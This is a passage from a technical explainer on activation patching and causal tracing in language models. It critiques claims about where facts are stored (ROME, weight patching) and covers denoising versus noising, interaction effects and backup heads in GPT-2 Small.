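Meng and colleagues hypothesised that middle-layer MLPs store facts. In their account, each of these MLPs receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. These outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the last token. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

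A claim about where a fact is stored is a claim about the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Patching changes activations, which the model recomputes on every run. The clean, corrupted and patched runs all use the same weights, so the experiment doesn't compare weights that hold the fact with weights that don't. Patching an MLP's output even bypasses that MLP's weights, because the saved vector replaces the one they would have produced.

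| Claim about the Colosseum | Does restoring the MLP outputs test it? |
|---|---|
| The outputs raise the probability of "Rome" when the subject is noisy | Yes, this is the measurement |
| The outputs specify "Rome" as well as identifying the building | No, a later component could supply the city |
| These MLPs introduced the information | No, it could have been in their input already |
| Their weights hold the link between the building and the city | No, all runs use the same weights |
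| No other weights hold the link | No, other layers could hold copies |

A bright cell establishes the first row. Claiming that the cell stores the information requires at least the next three rows as well, and calling it "the" location of the fact also requires the last.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to illustrate how much a bright cell can fail to show. An attention head in the model's first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when the two words occur together. No other component matters. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

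| State patched | Does denoising restore "Prize"? | Does noising break "Prize"? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | No | Yes |
| Embedding of "Peace" | No | Yes |
| Output of the attention head | No | Yes |
| Output of the neuron | Yes | Yes |

A denoising heatmap of this model has one bright cell, at the neuron. The neuron's saved output comes from a run in which both embeddings and the attention head were clean, so the patch also carries their effects. Patching in this output is enough to restore the answer, but the neuron couldn't have produced that output without the components whose cells are dark.

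In this model, the neuron's weights link the two words to "Prize", so its bright cell happens to mark where the information is stored. But suppose the neuron's signal reaches the prediction only through a relay in a third layer, which passes on whatever it receives. Restoring the relay's output also produces "Prize", so its cell is just as bright, but the relay's weights contain nothing about the Nobel Prize.

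The set of bright cells also depends on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing only one of the two words to find out which component depends on which input. If only "Nobel" changes, the embedding of "Peace" is already correct, so restoring the attention head's output alone is enough. If only "Peace" changes, restoring its embedding is enough. The model's weights are the same in every case, so if bright cells marked where the fact is stored, the fact would have to move between components whenever the corrupted prompt changed.

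Something similar happens in a real model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, applies causal tracing to three ways of asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

| Prompt | Layer that causal tracing picks out |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

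Other facts behaved similarly. The peaks tended to fall in the same region of the model, so the results are stronger evidence against naming a single layer than against naming a broad region. They also show that something other than storage affects the peak. Two of the prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower". In a left-to-right model, the clean states at those words, and anything the MLPs retrieve there, are identical in both prompts. If the peaks at layers 16 and 20 are both at the subject, the shift between them must come from how later positions use the restored states, or from the random noise.

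### What a successful edit adds

Meng and colleagues tried to close the gap between states and weights by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over short texts that end with the subject. To find the value v, an optimiser searches for an MLP output that makes the model give a new answer, for example "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then replaces W with

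W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it reduces interference with other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the old key now retrieves the new value.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model ranked the new answer above the original for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it ranked the correct answer above the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the early site. They took this match as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

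The argument has some force because they compared many layers and tokens rather than only the one they expected to work. However, the optimiser chooses v for its effect on the answer, so an edit can succeed wherever an MLP's output can influence the prediction, even if the original fact was somewhere else. They also conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. If that is true, a successful edit at layer 18 is no evidence that the original association was in layer 18 rather than layer 12.

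### Tracing and editing, one fact at a time

The results of tracing and editing matched on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also match for individual facts. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better in the layers where tracing shows a large effect for it.

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. One edit, for instance, moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. For each fact and layer, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time, took the largest effect at any token, and converted it into a restoration score for the probability of the correct answer. They measured the success of an edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new, false answer towards 1:

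rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99%. Hase and colleagues then calculated how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score.

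| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages alone overstate the case. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance comes from its poorer results in that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

Their other experiments largely meet this objection. They compared four editing methods on four other goals, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the correct answer for a noisy subject. The edit layer explained 58.5% of the variance in these tests on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect was most clearly related to the results when they fine-tuned the model to answer correctly for a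 noisy subject, the task that most resembles causal tracing. Tests with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes and other measures of success supported the same conclusion.

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing measures something different from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing finds where a model's states carry a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing finds where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. An edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. This defends causal tracing as a measurement, but it removes the main support for the claim that bright states show where facts are stored, because editing was the experiment that connected those states to the weights. Hase and colleagues sometimes fall back on this claim themselves, as when they ask why edits succeed in layers where the model doesn't store the fact, even though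 their only evidence for where it is stored is causal tracing.

### Edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which edits seem to confirm a location until one tries editing other locations. They repeated an earlier study that made Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. The method is to select the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones and add a fixed vector to each head's output. Editing the selected heads this way worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16.

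Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. The selected heads now did about as well as training without any restriction on heads, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. This result is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough to match it, and none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones particularly well. The selected heads had seemed better largely because the fixed vectors were a weaker editing method.

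The study is more relevant to the editing argument than to the early MLP site, because it selected heads with classifiers instead of patching, and truthfulness is a broad behaviour, not a single fact. It does show that a successful edit needs to be compared with equally well-optimised edits at other locations. Meng and colleagues' sweep over layers and tokens partly provides this comparison, since ROME optimises a new value for each location. In GPT-J, though, the same kind of comparison produced high rewrite scores almost everywhere.

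### Prompts without two clear sites

The objections so far concern what the two bright sites mean. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, also question how general the sites are. When they applied causal tracing to grammatical agreement, as in the choice of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers", they could no longer distinguish the early MLP site from the late attention site. The same was true of many factual prompts, and they report that averaging the effects didn't separate the sites. Meng and colleagues' averages do show both sites, so the pattern seems to depend on which prompts a researcher traces.

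Niu and colleagues also examined what ROME edits change. After an edit meant to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, edits succeeded on more than 96% of the edited prompts but much less often on reversed or synonymous ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of token expression, which they don't regard as knowledge.

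The failure on reversed prompts is compatible with storage in a limited sense. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction, and inferred that the model stores the two directions separately. Weights that link "Canada" to "Ottawa" but not "Ottawa" to "Canada" still hold an association, whether or not it counts as knowledge. The failure on synonyms limits what a successful edit can establish. ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, and "tooth pain" may produce a different key from "toothache". If so, the edit can change how the model continues one expression without changing a general fact about the ailment.

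### Independent evidence for the early MLPs

Separate evidence suggests that MLPs at the subject tokens do add information about the subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

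They converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into words, using the step that normally turns the final state into logits. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL's embeddings, it averaged only 19.3% even for the best token of each subject.

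To find where the extra words came from, Geva and colleagues zeroed either the MLP or the attention outputs at the subject for ten consecutive layers. The early MLPs were the main source. This supports a role for MLPs without relying on noisy embeddings or restored states. However, zeroed outputs are also unnatural, and counting the words doesn't show that the model uses them to answer.

Geva and colleagues also used attention knockout, which blocks one position from reading another. Blocking the last position from reading the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the other words in earlier layers reduced the probability by 35% to 45%. They infer that the last position first receives the relation, such as "is owned by", and then uses it to extract the matching property from the subject.

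This account only partly supports the storage hypothesis. The early MLPs do add facts about the subject, but they add many at once, and another component has to select the right one. Attention layers did this in about 70% of predictions, and their heads' weights often contained links between subjects and properties too. The model may therefore store the link between the Colosseum and Rome partly in MLPs and partly in attention heads. Geva and colleagues also emphasise lower MLP layers than the middle ones that earlier work singled out.

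### Storage claims in diffusion language models

Papers from 2026 still infer storage directly from patching effects. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) patches groups of components and measures the effect on gender bias. It takes a positive effect to mean that the components "store stereotype information" and a negative effect to mean that they store anti-stereotype information. By the same test, the relay added to the Nobel example would count as storing information, although it only passes it on.

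The same reading also appears in work on masked diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps, with each position able to read the text on both sides of it. *TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song et al., 2026) added noise to the subject in LLaDA-8B-Base, a model of this type, and then restored the subject's state in one layer at one step. The heatmaps average eight facts and plot layers against steps. The residual stream had its largest effects in layers 8 to 19 during the early steps, while MLP and attention outputs had much smaller effects. Under the heading "Where MDLM facts live", the paper concludes that the residual stream carries the factual content, in contrast to the early MLP that ROME identified.

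It is fair to say that the residual stream carries information, but facts can't be stored there because it has no weights of its own. The comparison with the MLPs is also uneven, since a residual-stream patch at layer 19 includes the results of all the earlier layers, while an MLP patch replaces only what one MLP adds to the stream.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, restored several MLPs at a time and reached the opposite conclusion about them. In the diffusion models LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B, they found an early MLP site at the subject's last token, as in two comparable left-to-right models, but with weaker and more spread-out peaks. The number of MLPs restored at once could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, though they also used different facts and models. Park and Jo interpret the site as the place where the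 model recalls facts. However, the best layers to edit overlapped with the site without matching it exactly, so they chose layers by testing edits directly.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, tested how much of the pattern depends on the number of layers patched at once. They masked the subject in LLaDA-8B instead of adding noise, since masks are part of the model's normal input. Ten-layer windows produced an early peak in layers 0 to 8 and a late one in layers 18 to 25. With single-layer patches, no MLP in either range scored above about 0.03. Guo and colleagues describe the late peak as an artefact of summing many small, redundant effects. The early peak remained, but only as a joint effect of several layers.

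| Clean outputs restored | Restoration score |
|---|---|
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

They then let the subject's tokens in layer 0 attend only to the words that express the relation, and this preserved 84% of that attention layer's effect. The early MLPs therefore seem to work on a mixture of the subject and the question about it, much as the neuron in the Nobel example works on a mixture of two words. The score of 0.781 doesn't show that these MLPs can work without the attention layer, because their saved outputs come from a clean run in which attention had already supplied the relation.

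Guo and colleagues still say that the early MLPs look up the fact. Their results make this more plausible for a block of eight layers, given the right input, than for any single cell. But their experiments don't compare different weights, so they don't establish whether a component introduces a signal or passes it on.

### Patching weights instead of states

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that difference. The method needs a base model and a specialised model, which has the same architecture but gained some ability through further training. Both models receive the same input. The researcher copies the weights of one component from the specialised model into the base model and measures how much of the ability appears.

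Suppose the specialised model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome" and the base model does not. Training has changed one MLP so that it writes "Rome" at the landmark's position, and both models have the same attention head, which copies this signal to the last position. The restoration scores below are for copying a single component from the specialised model into the base model.

| Component | Copying its output | Copying its weights |
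|---|---|---|
| MLP that writes "Rome" | 1 | 1 |
| Attention head that copies it | 1 | 0 |

Copying the head's output into the base model brings the signal with it, but copying the head's weights changes nothing, because the base model already has the same weights and still has no signal for the head to copy. Together, the two measurements show that the MLP is the source and the head is a relay, which patching states alone can't show.

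Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following. They first calculated the average difference that an instruction makes to the specialised model's residual stream at one chosen layer and position. F then measures how closely a model's state at that place matches the direction of this difference. The score for a component c is the average over inputs of

(F(base model with c's specialised weights) − F(base model)) / (F(specialised model) − F(base model))

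They copied the query and output weights for an attention head, and the input and output weights for an MLP neuron. Because testing every neuron this way would take too much computation, they screened the neurons with a faster gradient-based approximation. The candidate sources were mostly in shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed the signal, and later components turned it into a response. A heatmap of states could make the middle-layer heads look like the origin of the ability, even though much of what they pass on comes from earlier layers.

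Weight patching also has limits. If training changed both a source and the relay that it needs, copying either one alone may have no effect. The score measures similarity to one internal direction, so it depends on how well that direction represents the ability. The method can also find only what differs between the two models. Both GPT-2 XL and any ordinary fine-tuned version of it already link the Colosseum to Rome, so comparing them would not show where that link is stored. A researcher could train the fact into a model that lacks it and trace the change, but briefly training on one fact may not put it in the same weights as pretraining on a large body of text.

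## Why dark cells can matter and effects do not add up

A component's effect can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. A dark cell therefore does not necessarily mean that a component is idle, and the sum of several cells is not necessarily the effect of patching those components together. Both misreadings are easy to make because a heatmap gives each component its own cell, as if its effect were fixed.

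The first error also appears in teaching material. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets non-experts drag a state from one run into another. The paper says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That is possible, but the patched state may also hold the information and have no effect without a second state, which the patch left corrupted. Or later layers may have read the corrupted tokens again and overridden its effect.

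### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit of three components, A, B and C, to explain the problem. C combines the signals of A and B, and the output equals C. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is.

In the running example, an AND circuit could arise if the tokenizer split a landmark's name into two pieces and a neuron activated only when both pieces were correct. An OR circuit could arise if two attention heads each brought "Rome" to the final position and either one alone was enough.

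The table gives the output after each patch.

| Patched | AND, denoising | AND, noising | OR, denoising | OR, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A patch has an effect if its entry differs from the top row. In the AND circuit, denoising finds only C, because restoring A leaves B corrupted, and restoring B leaves A corrupted. Noising finds all three. In the OR circuit, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C, because the model still has a clean B when A is corrupted. (Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR circuit prints "denoising" twice where it means noising.)

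The same table shows why adding cells doesn't reliably give their joint effect. Patching A and B together changes the output by 1 in all four cases. Their separate effects add up to 0 for AND under denoising and for OR under noising, and to 2 in the other two cases. The sum can therefore be too low or too high, and the heatmap doesn't show which.

### "Sufficient to restore" does not mean "essential"

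In the OR circuit, A has a bright cell under denoising because restoring it alone is enough to restore the output. But A is not essential, because the model gives the same output when only A is corrupted. In the AND circuit, A is essential, but its cell is dark under denoising because restoring it alone has no effect on the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda use more careful wording, with "sufficient to restore" for denoising and "necessary to maintain" for noising. "Sufficient" here means in the corrupted run, with the help of everything the two prompts share, while "necessary" means in the clean run, where any substitute for the component is still working.

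A paper's vocabulary can leave the patching direction unclear. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on symbolic tasks such as picking the entity with the largest value of some attribute. Some models answered directly, while others first wrote out the intermediate values (chain of thought). The paper describes its heatmaps as causal tracing and calls the states in the bright cells "essential for producing the correct answer".

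Causal tracing normally means denoising, which can't show that a cell is "essential." But the paper's appendix describes noising, in which the researchers copied a corrupted state into the clean run and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer fell. For the prompts they tested, it is therefore fair to call a cell with a large effect "essential."

Pengmei and colleagues' reading of the dark cells is weaker. On the comparison and sorting tasks, the models that answered directly had large patching effects in layers 1 to 7. The models that wrote out their reasoning had no such pattern, and the paper concludes that these models show "no clear causal correspondence" between tokens and the answer.

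An OR circuit would also produce dark cells under noising. For example, a model that has written out each entity's value may be able to get that value from either the written text or its state at the entity's name, so corrupting only one source might change little. Alternatively, the metric could hide an effect, because log probability barely changes while the model remains nearly certain. Corrupting several positions together would test the first explanation, and measuring the logit difference would test the second.

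### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the gap between denoising and noising as a single quantity. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. M is the component under study, and M(a) and M(a′) are its outputs on the two prompts. Y is the metric, such as the logit difference. Four runs are needed:

- Y(a) is the metric in the clean run.
- Y(a′) is the metric in the corrupted run.
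- Y(a′, M(a)) is the metric when the model processes the corrupted prompt with M's clean output.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the metric when the model processes the clean prompt with M's corrupted output.

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, PIE, and noising measures the natural indirect effect, NIE:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The difference between them is the interaction effect, INT:

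INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

The names vary between authors. Judea Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the quantity called PIE here, so readers should check the formulas before comparing papers.

For component A in the AND circuit, PIE is 0, NIE is 1 and INT is +1. In the OR circuit, PIE is 1, NIE is 0 and INT is −1. The interaction is positive when the component has a larger effect with the rest of the model in its clean state, and negative when it has a smaller effect, perhaps because other components already have the same effect.

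The total effect of changing the prompt, Y(a) − Y(a′), splits into three parts:

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

The pure direct effect (PDE) is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the effect of switching to the clean prompt while M keeps its corrupted value. For A in the AND circuit, PIE and PDE are both 0, so the whole effect is interaction. A's share of the effect is undefined, because neither A nor the rest of the circuit produces any of it alone.

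### When the two directions agree

Let z be the residual stream that M writes into, and let Ψ(z) be the value of the metric that the later layers produce from it. Suppose Ψ is affine, meaning that it is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of z:

Ψ(z) = c + w · z

Changing M's output from corrupted to clean adds a vector δ_M to z, which changes the metric by w · δ_M whatever else z contains. Denoising and noising then give the same number, and the interaction is zero. Real transformers aren't affine, because attention, MLPs and normalisation are all nonlinear functions of their inputs.

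Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a formula for the general case:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

δ_B is the clean-minus-corrupted difference in everything that reaches z without passing through M, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs, and it measures the curvature of the later computation. The interaction is therefore small if M's output barely differs between the prompts, if δ_B is small, or if the later computation is nearly linear in that region.

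If m is A's value and b is B's, the AND circuit computes m × b and the OR circuit computes m + b − m × b. The product term is the interaction, and its sign is positive for AND and negative for OR.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers ranked all of a model's attention heads by each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small.

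| Task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | A different starting year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | New names, with none repeated | 0.509 |

The two directions almost agree when the prompts are close and diverge when they are further apart. The gap can be wider in larger models, with correlations of 0.15 for the indirect-object task with new names in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. The number of changed words is a poor guide to closeness. For example, the usual corrupted prompt for greater-than changes only the last two digits of one year, but those digits determine which answers are correct.

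Agreement between noising and denoising doesn't show that a heatmap is complete, either. With swapped names, both rankings leave all four of GPT-2 Small's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. With new names, noising ranks one of them second among all 144 heads. Using similar prompts can make the two rankings agree by removing the difference that made a component visible.

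Tests of circuit-finding methods on models compiled from hand-written programs can also be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions for any component in 99 of 129 such models. A method that ignores interactions could do well on those models and still fail on a trained one.

### Heads that change places in GPT-2 Small

The researchers studied the indirect-object task in more detail, using 1,000 prompt pairs. In each pair, the corrupted prompt has new names, none of them repeated. They patched each head at all positions and measured the change in the logit difference. The table shows five of the 26 heads in the known circuit, with their ranks out of 144 from most helpful to most harmful.

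| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction | Noising (NIE) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

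Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) has the brightest cell under denoising. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Someone who saw only the noising heatmap would consider it a minor head. The effect of head 9.6 even changes sign, because restoring it helps the corrupted run but corrupting it also helps the clean run.

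Conversely, head 8.6 is nearly blank under denoising but the most important of all 144 heads under noising. As an S-Inhibition head, it influences which name the Name Movers copy. Denoising restores its signal, but the corrupted prompt contains neither of the original names, so the Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy and the signal can do little for the answer.

A researcher who used either ranking to choose a circuit would make predictable mistakes. If they kept the top 26 heads, the number in the known circuit, then under denoising they would discard eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position. Under noising they would keep all nine but discard head 9.6. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers would also fall from between ranks 4 and 12 under denoising to between ranks 15 and 128 under noising.

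### Patching more heads can do less damage

Components also interact when a researcher patches them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 circuit heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The larger intervention did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

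Noising only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Adding this to the 4.75 lost by noising the circuit predicts a loss of 6.19 for noising all the heads, but the actual loss was 3.68. With the circuit already corrupted, noising the other heads raised the logit difference by about 1.1, so those heads shift the output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact but towards the wrong name when it is corrupted.

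Adding individual effects can also understate the joint effect. In the greater-than task, the researchers replaced the outputs of early MLPs with their averages over the corrupted prompts. Replacing MLP 1 (numbered from zero) lowered the metric by 0.374, and replacing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. These sum to 0.891, but replacing both lowered the metric by 1.107. The two overlap in function, so each matters more when the other is replaced. For MLP 0 and MLP 1, however, the sum overstated the joint effect by 0.286.

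For two components under noising, the exact relation is

joint effect of A and B = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The last term is the cross-interaction, which measures how the effect of one component changes when the other is already corrupted. Larger groups need a term for every pair, every triple and so on. For 26 heads, there are about 67 million terms, too many to measure by patching each group. A researcher who wants the effect of a particular group has to patch that group. Interactions are a separate problem from counting one unchanged signal in several successive layers, because they arise even when each component contributes something different.

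### Backup heads

The best-known OR-like circuits involve backup heads. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small and found that when they disabled the Name Mover heads, other heads partly compensated. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in the layers of another language model and named it the Hydra effect, also known as self-repair.

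Self-repair makes the original component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from the Hydra work that the backup restores about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference, disabling it would then reduce the difference by only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that the original head usually remains visible, though fainter.

A heatmap cell can be dim even when the component it represents directly contributes a lot to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of GPT-2 Small's three Name Mover heads to zero. These heads directly added about 2.52 to the logit difference in the intact model, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29.

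The paper attributes the small loss to eight backup heads, whose direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. But in its own figures, the contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the backup heads seem to be only part of the reason. Some of those 133 heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer, and weakening that effect helps the model as much as adding new support.

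The backups still matter. Removing them together with the Name Movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects predicts. In another test, the researchers removed the Name Movers but held the backups at their original outputs so they couldn't respond, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an idle component. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it isn't, and let b be the backup's activity. Suppose the output is

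q + (1 − q) × b

This is another way to write an OR circuit. While the main component is active (q = 1), the output is 1 whatever the value of the backup, b. Removing the backup therefore has no effect, and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero, so faster methods based on slopes miss it too. A component with the same activity that does not affect the output would give identical results. But once the main component is removed, the output equals b.

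Their proposed method therefore measures how much removing each candidate head changes the model's predictions, first with the Name Movers present and then with them removed. A head's score is the second effect minus the first. They evaluated the method by the chance that a known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.60, and the new method scored 0.94.

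When a different set of three heads was removed first, chosen to disturb the model about as much as removing the Name Movers did, the score fell to about 0.40. The method therefore responded to which heads were missing, not just to how much their removal disturbed the model. The method's eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight known backups, so a high rank is a reason to test a head further.

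The proof doesn't cover denoising, which starts from the corrupted run. If the corruption disables the main component, restoring a backup can reveal the backup's effect. This may be why denoising ranked four backup heads much higher than noising did.

But those four heads also show that a negative interaction doesn't identify a backup for any particular component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the three Name Movers and remeasured the four heads' noising effects. The effect barely changed for three of them. Head 10.2, which had only a small interaction, went from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The label "backup" covers a mixed group of heads, so each one's behaviour has to be tested separately.

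### A mismatch without any interaction

Researchers often compare a patching heatmap with the results of an ablation experiment, which deletes components. The two can disagree even if the model's components don't interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which each component adds a number to a score and the sign of the total determines the answer.

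Suppose a component contributes u to the score on the source prompt, which supplies the patched state, and v on the receiving prompt. Patching the component changes the receiving prompt's score by u − v, and deleting it changes the score by −v. Because only the patching effect depends on u, either effect can be large when the other is zero.

If two components each contribute −0.5 on the receiving prompt and +1 on the source prompt, the totals are −1 and +2, and the opposite signs give the prompts different answers. Patching either component alone into the receiving prompt changes its total to 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either one alone leaves a total of −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

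A component can determine the answer even when patching it has no effect. If a component contributes −1.5 on both prompts and the rest of the model contributes +0.5 on the receiving prompt, patching the component changes nothing, but deleting it raises the total from −1 to +0.5 and flips the answer.

This theorem compares patching with deletion by editing the weights. It does not compare denoising with noising, which would give effects of equal size in a purely additive model. It is still a useful warning about self-repair. Khemais points out that a strong patching effect combined with a weak deletion effect looks like a backup activating when needed, but here it arises in a model where no component responds to anything. Showing self-repair requires evidence that another component changed its behaviour, as Gong and colleagues provided when they held the backups at their original outputs.

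### Interactions as evidence

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against looking for a measure free of interactions. Denoising already leaves the interaction out, and it misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. They treat the interaction as a finding about the model, just as epidemiologists treat interactions as findings. In one study they cite, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older people. Averaging the effect across ages would hide this difference, which is the most important result.

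In GPT-2 Small, the two measures together separate heads with different roles. The three Name Movers have large positive effects under denoising and negative interactions. The heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect under denoising and positive interactions. The two Negative Name Movers are harmful in both directions and have positive interactions. A heatmap in one direction can't show these patterns. Running both directions gives the interaction for every cell but roughly doubles the number of patched runs.

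The patterns are easier to interpret here than elsewhere because earlier researchers had already worked out the heads' roles by disabling groups of them. The sign of an interaction doesn't identify a head's role by itself. Induction heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, but for different reasons. Corrupting an S-Inhibition head makes the induction heads less useful because it was passing on their signal. The same corruption makes the Negative Name Movers less harmful because part of their harm depends on that signal.

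An interaction of zero doesn't prove that a component is idle, either. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if a third component, D, is 1. Denoising A does nothing because B and D are still 0. Noising A does nothing because D is still 1. A's cell is dark in both heatmaps and its interaction is 0, but once D is corrupted, the output depends entirely on A and B.

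## Whether an averaged heatmap describes the individual prompts

Activation patching heatmaps, including those from patching in both directions, are usually averaged over many prompts because a single prompt pair may be unusual. The average can show a pattern that appears in none of the individual prompts. Readers tend to assume it shows how the model handles a typical prompt, which is right only if the prompts resemble one another.

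### Shapes that only the average has

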